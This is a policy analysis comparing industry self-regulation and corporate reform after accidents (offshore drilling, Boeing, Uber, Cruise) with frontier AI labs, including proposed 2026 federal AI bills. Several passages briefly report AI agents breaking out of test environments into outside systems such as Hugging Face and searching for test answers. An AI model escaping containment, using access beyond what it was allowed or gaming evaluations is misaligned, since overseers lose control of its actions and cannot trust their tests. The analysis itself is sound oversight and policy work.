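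The presidential commission that investigated Deepwater Horizon thought that the American Petroleum Institute (API) could not do well at both lobbying for the oil industry and setting its safety standards. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the commission argued that API had regularly resisted rules that regulators believed would make drilling safer, because those rules would cost its members money. Industry officials told the commission that API's own safety standards had suffered as a result, and had come to require only what almost any company could already do. Because the government relied on those standards, their weaknesses carried over into federal regulation.

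The commission wanted the industry to create a safety institute like INPO, alongside a stronger government regulator. It insisted that the institute be separate from API, because the public would not believe the industry had changed if a lobby controlled the body that policed it. The commission also recognised that oil companies compete more directly than nuclear utilities and are more reluctant to share information.

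API set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. The centre has its own board, collects safety data, shares lessons and helps companies audit their safety systems. But it is part of API, so the industry accepted the idea of a safety body and rejected the commission's main condition, that the body be separate from API. API's lobbying could affect the centre even if nobody interferes with its daily work. For example, if the centre collected data that supported a rule API opposes, API would have a reason to want the data kept private.

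### The government made the industry's own guide compulsory

In 1993, API published a voluntary guide to managing offshore safety, after the regulator had considered requiring companies to have safety plans. In October 2010, six months after the blowout, the Interior Department made the guide binding. The rule, known as SEMS (Safety and Environmental Management Systems), takes most of its content from the guide and requires companies operating offshore to analyse hazards, write operating procedures, train their workers and investigate incidents.

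The first version of the rule let a company use its own qualified staff to audit its system. A 2013 revision required someone from an accredited outside firm to lead the audit. The revision also gave every worker the authority to stop work that posed an immediate danger. That authority might have made a difference at OpenAI in June 2026.

The regulator later approved the Center for Offshore Safety, which is part of the industry's main lobby group, to accredit the audit firms. The industry therefore helps decide who is fit to audit it. The auditors must still meet the government's requirements, and the regulator can inspect platforms and penalise companies itself, but this falls short of the separation that the commission wanted.

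Federal rules can also weaken as memories of a disaster fade. The government issued a separate rule on preventing blowouts in 2016, relaxed parts of it in 2019 and tightened some of them again in 2023.

Researchers can't measure the centre's effect as they measured Responsible Care's, because the SEMS rule arrived at almost the same time as the centre and applied to members and non-members alike. Large blowouts are also too rare for a count of them to show whether safety has improved. If a disaster on this scale happened once every 30 years on average, there would be a 58% chance of going 16 years without one, even with no improvement in safety.

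### Penalties, audits and lobbying

| Programme | Who checks members | What a failing member risks |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Its own inspectors and staff from other utilities | Criticism from peers and higher insurance costs; the NRC can shut the plant |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Mostly the members themselves | Pressure from peers; no expulsions |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors, who check management systems | Possible loss of certification and membership |
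| Chemical distributors' code | Outside auditors, who check management systems | Expulsion and loss of business |
| Offshore safety rule from 2013 | Audits led by outside firms, and government inspectors | Government penalties |

The evidence is clearest for penalties. Responsible Care had almost none in its first decade, and its members did no better on pollution in that time than other companies. The distributors' association could put pressure on its members because the manufacturers backed it, much as the NRC backed INPO. A group of labs would also need outside backing to make its penalties matter.

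Outside audits appear to have achieved less than their supporters expected. Researchers could detect little benefit from certification when it covered procedures but not results. Certification might do more if auditors tested performance directly, or if the audited company did not choose and pay the auditor.

The case for separating safety from lobbying rests mostly on the commission's reasoning, which is persuasive but hasn't been properly tested. The distributors' code also came from a trade association, yet it was stricter than Responsible Care, so lobbying doesn't always prevent enforcement. Lobbying may matter more when an association writes standards that the government then adopts, as API did, because a weak standard then affects every company, not just the association's members.

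Two industries are too few to separate these influences. The chemical programme lacked penalties, outside checks and independence from a lobby, so its poor record on pollution can't show which of these gaps mattered most. In offshore drilling, the government intervened so quickly that nobody saw what the industry's centre would have done without it. Government inspectors can also visit chemical plants and rigs, but inspecting a model that runs on a company's own servers is harder to arrange.

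Even the chemical results depended on a federal reporting requirement, which Congress created in 1986 in response to Bhopal. King and Lenox could compare Responsible Care members with non-members because every large plant had to report its toxic releases. Without that requirement, the public would have had little more than the companies' own assessments, signed by their chief executives.

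## What happened when a single company failed and promised to reform?

Boeing, Uber and Cruise each promised to reform after serious accidents and wanted to stay in business under rules they helped write or apply. Frontier labs were in a similar position in the autumn of 2026. Cruise's car injured one person, and the company left out the worst part when it briefed regulators. It lost its permit within weeks of the accident. Uber's car killed someone, and the company joined an industry standards group 17 months later. Boeing's crashes killed 346 people and it broke its agreement with prosecutors, but it kept more authority over its own oversight than Cruise or Uber did.

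### Boeing engineers who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft is safe, but it doesn't have enough specialists to check every part. In 2009 it authorised a unit inside Boeing to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing paid the unit's engineers and managed their careers.

The arrangement works only if the FAA knows which parts it should examine itself. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful late in the design, and the FAA didn't fully understand what it could do. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's certification engineers. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an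 Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the dismissal order of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2025).

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve the engineers who join a manufacturer's unit and review critical design features before delegating work on them. Companies face penalties for pressuring those engineers or hiding safety-critical information.

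Boeing later won an exception to the same law. The Act barred the FAA from certifying aircraft after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX by then and lobbied for relief. Less than four years after the second crash, Congress lifted the deadline for both versions, on condition that Boeing added other safety features.

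### Boeing's agreement with prosecutors

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving regulators about the software. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept certain promises, including one to run an effective anti-fraud programme. Boeing admitted the conspiracy and paid a $243.6 million fine, according to Claims Journal (2025). No independent monitor checked its progress, so prosecutors relied on Boeing's own reports.

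On 5 January 2024, two days before the charge was due to lapse, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Accident investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing.

In May the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. According to the department's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Boeing did so by failing to design, implement and enforce an anti-fraud programme throughout its operations. The finding was about fraud prevention, not bolts, and a good anti-fraud programme might not have kept the panel on. But prosecutors reached it when Boeing was under intense scrutiny, and it is uncertain whether they would have done so if the flight had gone normally.

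The next two attempts at a settlement ended with weaker supervision than prosecutors had first sought. Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December. In May 2025 prosecutors agreed not to prosecute Boeing, which would pay or invest another $1.1 billion, including $455 million for compliance, safety and quality. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor, though the consultant would report to the government.

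O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He agreed with lawyers for the victims' families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal, but thought the law gave him no grounds to refuse. The families then went to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026), which ruled against them in March. The judges held that the families could no longer challenge the 2021 agreement, because Boeing's breach had ended it, and that the court had no power to review the substance of the dismissal. The court refused to rehear the case in May and its ruling took effect in June 2026, so no judge with the power to change the terms ever decided whether they were strict enough.

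Boeing has also regained some of its delegated work. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting it issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for each new 787. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue these certificates again in alternate weeks. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit to protect the engineers better, but that managers could still retaliate against them. Amodei's embedded evaluators would avoid part of this problem, because they wouldn't depend on the lab for promotion.

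### Uber reformed before the investigators reported

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, as designed, delayed braking for a second.

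Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to make up for such limitations. She was streaming a television show and had glanced at her phone 23 times in the previous three minutes. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The previous autumn it had cut each car's crew from two people to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and it had no safety department.

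The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and traced several contributing failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

Uber stopped testing on all public roads the day after the crash, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its right to test in the state. KQED reported that Uber brought in a former NTSB chairman, Christopher Hart, to advise on safety culture. Uber also commissioned an outside review and met with the NTSB's investigators, who told the company about problems as they found them.

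Nine months later Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. It had put the second person back in the car, left the Volvo's braking on, and installed cameras that alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away. It had also set up a safety department independent of the engineers developing the car, and any employee could ask to halt testing for safety reasons.

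Uber told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash. Like OpenAI's estimate for its new monitors, this claim came from the company's own test, done with the benefit of hindsight.

The NTSB concluded that Uber's new supervision of operators, together with a planned safety management system (a formal process for finding and controlling risks), "begins to address" the deficiencies behind the crash. It recommended that Uber finish the system, which Uber expected to take until 2024. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, so nobody knows whether it would have finished the system as promised.

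Most of the NTSB's recommendations were for other organisations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had invited developers to submit safety self-assessments. Only 16 had done so, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them, and it wanted Arizona to review companies' safety plans before letting them test. Even thorough reforms at Uber would not have stopped other developers from making the same mistakes.

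### Uber joins the rule-writers

Uber gained a role in writing industry standards before the NTSB had finished its report. The engineering standards body SAE International, Ford, General Motors (GM) and Toyota had formed the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) to develop best practices for self-driving vehicles. Uber became its first new member on 13 August 2019, according to AVSC's *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium Welcomes Uber ATG as First New Member* (2019). Uber's head of self-driving safety said the company looked forward to contributing its safety knowledge.

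The consortium released its first best practice that November, days before the NTSB adopted its report. According to Roads & Bridges' *AV Safety Consortium releases best practices for operator training, oversight* (2019), the guidance covered how to select, train and supervise the people who sit in test cars, which Uber had done badly in Tempe. Members said they would follow it, but AVSC (2019) described its use as "entirely voluntary".

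According to SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, SAE added the consortium's text to its guidance on road testing in December 2020 and upgraded that guidance from an information report to a recommended practice. A text written by a handful of companies thus became part of the profession's general guidance in about a year, though there was still no one to enforce it. It isn't clear how much Uber contributed. Supervising test drivers was an obvious subject after Tempe, and the other members might well have chosen it without Uber.

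### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a self-driving company that GM mostly owned, had been expanding quickly. On 10 August 2023 California's utilities commission approved a larger driverless taxi service in its *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023). On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped. Its software misread the impact as a collision from the side, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

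Cruise (2024) published the fullest account of what it did next, a report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise and GM. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the car had dragged the woman. More than 100 employees knew by the time Cruise began meeting officials later that morning, and the dragging was described as "the biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting.

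Cruise's staff nevertheless didn't mention the dragging to the mayor's office, NHTSA or California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). They planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. The employee playing it had a poor internet connection, so the officials probably didn't see the dragging clearly. That afternoon the video played properly for city transport, police and fire officials, who asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said it was.

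Cruise was less open with journalists. Early news stories had wrongly blamed its car for the first collision, and its leaders were so intent on correcting them that they neglected almost everything else. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended just before its own car hit the woman, and kept showing it well into the afternoon, hours after it had the full recording. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, considers this the clearest wrong in the case and argues that Cruise misled the public, at some point intentionally.

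Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it had to send NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. It had given a paralegal most of the responsibility for these reports, with little supervision from its lawyers. Cruise included the dragging in its 30-day report after GM urged it to.

By then the DMV had learned about it from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Cruise stopped driverless operations in all its cities, recalled 950 vehicles to correct their driving software, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Eleven employees who had some involvement in the briefings left.

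### An investigation that the company paid for

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead them. It had not interviewed any of the regulators, and some contractors who had been at the scene declined to talk or didn't reply.

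Smith points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's, although GM was also a client. Cruise blacked out much of the engineering analysis that came with the report, including even the number of cameras on the car. In Smith's view, a company in that position could accept competitors learning such details.

Federal prosecutors took a harsher view of Cruise's written reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the US Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission doesn't flatly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding, because Cruise had said that finding was about the oral briefings on 3 October. But anyone who relied on the firm's report would have thought better of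 Cruise than the later admission justified.

The investigation was still useful. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings, sharing some privileged documents and making witnesses available. A review that a company commissions can reveal many embarrassing facts. Its judgement of what people intended deserves less weight, because the company has the most to lose on that question.

### What Cruise paid

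Cruise's fines were small. It offered the utilities commission $75,000, then paid the legal maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days on which it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). A commission judge found that Cruise had failed to give a full account throughout that period, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*.

In September 2024, NHTSA announced a further penalty of $1.5 million against Cruise for incomplete crash reports. Cruise told the agency that it had corrected four reports. It also had to submit regular reports and meet with the agency every quarter, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. The criminal case added $500,000, bringing the total to about $2.1 million.

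Losing the permit did far more harm because it stopped the driverless service in Cruise's home city. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would no longer fund Cruise's robotaxis. It attributed the decision to growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, not to the crash.

### The accident or the handling?

| | Boeing | Uber | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 346 deaths in two crashes | One death | One serious injury, after another driver had hit the same woman |
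| Disclosure | Deceived regulators about the software before the crashes | Stopped testing the next day and worked with investigators | Left the dragging out of briefings and two written reports |
| Outside investigation | Congress, prosecutors and accident investigators | NTSB, plus a review that Uber commissioned | A law firm that Cruise and GM hired, then prosecutors |
| Who could impose a penalty | FAA and prosecutors | Arizona, by suspending tests; the NTSB could only recommend | State and federal regulators, and prosecutors |
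| Later say over rules | Won an exception from Congress and regained some certification work | Joined the industry consortium | Little time to seek one, since GM ended funding after 14 months |

Uber and Cruise are the closest comparison because both were developing self-driving cars on public roads. Uber's accident was worse and more clearly its own fault, yet Uber was testing again within nine months, and other companies accepted it as a partner on safety standards. Cruise never restarted its driverless service. This suggests that how a company handles an accident can matter more than the accident itself.

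The fines are stronger evidence because they don't require comparing Cruise with a different company. All three were for what Cruise had failed to report, not for the crash.

The reasons for the suspension are more mixed. Before it would consider restoring the permit, the DMV wanted an explanation of why Cruise had not shared complete information at first, a root-cause analysis, and proof that Cruise had tested its fixes. In a private message after the suspension, Cruise's chief legal officer wrote that the DMV's main concern was the car's failure to recognise that a person was underneath it, and that the poor briefing came second. If Cruise had told the DMV everything on 3 October, it might still have lost its permit, but it would probably have regained it more easily.

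The question hardly makes sense for Boeing, because its deception came before the crashes and helped cause them. Boeing misled the FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn about the software, and in October 2022 a court found that this conspiracy had directly harmed the people who died.

Boeing kept its influence anyway, probably because airlines and the US government depend on it. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and Boeing also sells military aircraft to the US government. San Francisco could do without Cruise because Waymo already offered driverless rides there. If governments come to depend on frontier labs as they do on Boeing, a lab's continued influence after an incident will be poor evidence that it has regained trust.

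Three cases are too few to show whether concealment does more damage than an accident, especially when all three are famous because they went badly and accidents that companies hid successfully can't be studied. The companies also differed in size, in the harm they did and in the regulators they faced. Uber and Cruise both eventually left the business, even though Uber had been candid. Experiments on self-disclosure also favour coming forward, but they measure the opinions of people who have learned about the problem, so they don't show how a company fares when concealment works.

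Known cases of concealment can make hiding a fault look more expensive than it is on average. Suppose, as an invented example, that admitting a serious fault costs a company $300 million in lost business, while hiding it costs nothing if it stays secret and $1 billion if it comes out. If the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding the fault costs $200 million on average, which is less than admitting it, even though every known case of concealment ended in a $1 billion loss. Admitting the fault is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 30%.

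Cruise was unlikely to escape discovery, because its car had hit someone on a city street, emergency crews had attended, and one set of officials had seen the full video. AI labs can be much more likely to escape it, because the victims may never notice, as with Anthropic's intrusions. In such cases, fear of ending up like Cruise may not be enough to make a lab come forward.

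## Do labs ask for rules after an incident in order to shape them in their own favour?

Boeing persuaded Congress to relax a deadline in the law that its two crashes had prompted. Frontier labs got involved earlier, proposing federal laws before Congress had passed any. OpenAI moved towards stricter rules after the Hugging Face incident, though it had already been moving that way. Anthropic, which had the stronger reputation for wanting regulation, privately circulated a bill that was weaker in important ways than the one already before Congress.

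### What counts as regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new major carrier to start up since it was created in 1938. A rule like that is worth a great deal to each existing company but costs each passenger only a little, so the companies lobby much harder than the passengers.

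Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought researchers were too quick to see capture wherever an industry benefited from a rule. They define capture as regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest by the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry tried to cause the move and plausibly had the power to do so.

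By this test, nobody can yet show that the labs have captured federal AI law, because Congress has not passed a law on frontier safety. We can only ask whether they have been trying to capture it. A lab that benefits from its own proposal has not necessarily been trying to, since a good rule can also benefit the company that suggests it.

### Three reasons to ask for rules

One selfish reason for a lab to ask for regulation is that it can burden competitors more than the lab itself. Suppose outside audits, and the staff to deal with them, cost every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of the budget of a lab that spends $10 billion a year on development, but 20% of the budget of one that spends $100 million. The large lab gains overall if the rule drives away competitors that would have taken more than $20 million a year of its profits. Exempting developers that spend less than $1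 billion a year would protect the small lab only until it grew past that threshold, when it would face the full cost.

Another reason to ask for rules is to head off stricter ones. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this. Suppose a new law would be worth $30 million to the public, but campaigning for it would cost $10 million, leaving a net gain of $20 million. If companies voluntarily adopt a weaker standard worth $22 million, the law would add only $8 million, so the campaigners give up. The public is $2 million better off than if it had campaigned for the law, because it gets most of the benefit without paying for a campaign. Heading off a law is therefore not always bad for the public. It can hurt the public when the voluntary standard is worth less than it appears to be, as Responsible Care's pollution code probably was.

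Companies can also support one law to avoid another. Under pre-emption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. A company facing strict state laws may sincerely want a federal law and still gain from it if that law sets a weak ceiling.

The third reason is to protect a reputation that the whole industry shares, as nuclear utilities and chemical companies did when the public could not tell one company in their industry from another. King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) compared such a reputation to common land that any one user can spoil. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public also has no independent way to tell an AI lab with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. Companies can respond by raising everyone's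 standards or by helping outsiders see the differences. A careful lab should welcome outside checks that set it apart, but a careless one gains more from a seal of approval that every member of an industry group gets.

### What OpenAI wanted before and after the incident

OpenAI published its plan for a federal law on 2 June 2026, more than five weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asked Congress to require risk assessments, annual outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks.

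CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the system would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late. She also warns that Congress could cancel existing state laws years before CAISI had working tests to replace them.

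Khan's main concern about capture is the tests. OpenAI wanted CAISI to work with the labs on ways to measure whether AI is speeding up its own development, using data the labs supply. She argues that whoever defines the measure decides what counts as dangerous. Congress could pass a neutral law and still end up with the industry's rules if the labs had shaped the benchmarks. She accepts that CAISI needs the labs' expertise but wants it to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them.

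The June plan would have left a gap in reporting for the kind of accident OpenAI had soon afterwards. It called for reports of critical incidents "involving deployed models", but the break-in happened during an internal test, and an unreleased prototype caused most of the damage. OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report, although the public was already using the other model involved. A team inside OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet about a week before the plan came out, but nothing suggests that the people who wrote the plan knew.

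On 15 July, just before the company learned of its own role, Lehane (2026) set out its position in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He warned of "policy creep" in the states and said that states should not have to conduct highly technical reviews, which federal experts could do better.

Eight weeks later, Lehane endorsed a California bill to designate organisations that assess AI risks. He still preferred that the federal government require such assessments, but now thought California should go ahead in the meantime. He also extended the duty to notify victims so that it covers incidents "during development or evaluation", which closes much of the gap in the June plan.

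The wider duty to notify is the clearest sign that OpenAI learned from the incident, because it covers what the earlier wording left out. The endorsements are weaker evidence, since they came after the legislature's votes and Lehane did not attribute them to the break-in.

OpenAI had also been accepting more regulation for some time. OpenAI (2025) asked California in August of that year to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed a similar European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In April 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, a company would have kept that protection only if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published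 safety reports. By June, before the incident, OpenAI was saying that the law should contain no "blanket safe harbors" for severe harm, so the incident can't explain that change.

Some of the June plan remained unchanged. In his September post, Lehane calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but doesn't say who could order a lab to stop. He still refers to the June plan as the path to a federal law, and doesn't withdraw its limits on CAISI or its call to override the states.

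### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the break-in. They had released a draft in June, so the bill did not originate with the incident, but its supporters cited the incident to argue for it. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, said that an AI system breaking out of its developer's testing environment was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

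The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains how a developer's duties increase with its size. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on it and tell the government about critical safety incidents, including loss of control. A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pass a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time and must refer a model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of deciding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

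The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing and in court. OpenAI's June plan did not include a comparable suspension process.

Even this power might not have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. An official who saw agents searching for test answers in June 2026 would have struggled to show such a risk. The duty to report a loss of control would have been more useful, if OpenAI's staff had recognised one.

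Courts can fine companies up to $1 million per day for each violation of the audit and reporting rules. At that maximum, a 100-day violation would cost $100 million, which is 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year but twice the annual revenue of one that earns $50 million. In June, Anthropic had instead proposed fines tied to a company's global revenue and rising with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Such fines hurt large companies as much as small ones, so a large lab that supports them is giving up an advantage.

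The bill would override new state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, including those in California's SB 53. When the June draft came out, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told Gizmodo (*New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*) that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Americans for Responsible Innovation listed major outstanding objections within a day of seeing the July version, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog. Other advocates were more positive, including Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now, who said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the sponsors had taken in extensive feedback from across civil society.

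Freedman and Hadfield support the bill because it would create a profession of safety experts outside the labs. They note that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. They have an interest in the idea, since Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification.

A verifier hired and paid by the lab it checks would have a reason to be lenient. The bill's sponsors tried to limit this by requiring licences and a yearly report by Congress's auditors on how independent the verifiers are. Khan suggests that government staff could do the assessments, because private assessors make most sense when officials have too much work, and there are only about five frontier developers.

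OpenAI announced its support for parts of the bill on 15 September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. It was the first time OpenAI had done so in a bill, but its June plan had already asked Congress for mandatory audits and assessments, so the incident did not force it into this position. The Secretary's power to suspend a model is a harder test of OpenAI's support, because the company's own plan had ruled out that power for CAISI.

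Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the full House by 17 September.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had a stronger record of asking for regulation than OpenAI did. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First, a group backing candidates who favoured AI safety rules. A rival group planned to spend $125 million on candidates who wanted lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In June, Anthropic called for mandatory independent testing and legal authority for the government to block or delay dangerous releases. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposed rules would apply to companies that trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations and had more than either $500 million in AI revenue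 or $1 billion in research spending.

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

| | OpenAI's June plan | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the largest labs | CAISI before release, and outside auditors | Verifiers licensed by the government | Evaluators who certify themselves |
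| Who can stop a dangerous model | CAISI can only recommend changes | The Commerce Secretary, whose order the lab can challenge | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Who can update the standards | CAISI, working with the labs | The Commerce Department, within limits | Only Congress |
| State laws on the same risks | Overridden | Overridden on transparency, audits and reporting | Overridden, and states could not suspend a model on these grounds |

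Evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet a common standard. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use, and he thought it would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is under existing law.

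Hashim also considers the draft too rigid. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and with state laws overridden, only Congress could tighten the rules. Because AI changes quickly, a weak law that a lab secured in 2026 might remain in force through several generations of far more capable models.

However, Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on labs' security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's own experience may have helped with the section on containment, since its models had got into outside systems because of poorly sealed test environments. If so, the draft contains useful lessons from Anthropic's failure as well as terms that protect the company.

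*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a public reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft turned the June proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted, such as Amodei's ideas about slowing development, which were too new. He promised to revise the wording on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, but said the power needed safeguards against abuse. He compared it to officials' existing power to deal with urgent dangers in workplaces.

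Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, rejects the comparison because a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He says officials already did this to Anthropic's Fable 5 without a proper procedure, and that a formal procedure would be better for everybody.

Cimino's defence of the draft's threshold is stronger than his defence of its court procedure. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Cimino said Anthropic had taken the figures from California law. The figures are also almost the same as those in the FRONTIER Act, so critics who prefer that bill can't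 fairly treat them as a concession to Anthropic.

Anthropic may have acted more from fear of the government than from hostility to competitors. Hashim describes it as a company that a capricious executive branch has targeted and that now wants to protect itself. That fear is reasonable, and a court is a sensible safeguard against a vindictive official. But fear of the government doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why the Commerce Department should never be able to raise their standards. Those terms would make oversight easier for every large lab under any administration.

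### Would the rules hurt open-weight developers and small labs?

Some AI companies release open-weight models, which means they publish the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can download and run it. After the Hugging Face incident, these companies feared that rules written for companies like OpenAI would cripple this practice. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later, and Anthropic did not sign. Dozens of companies led by Nvidia then formed an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence.

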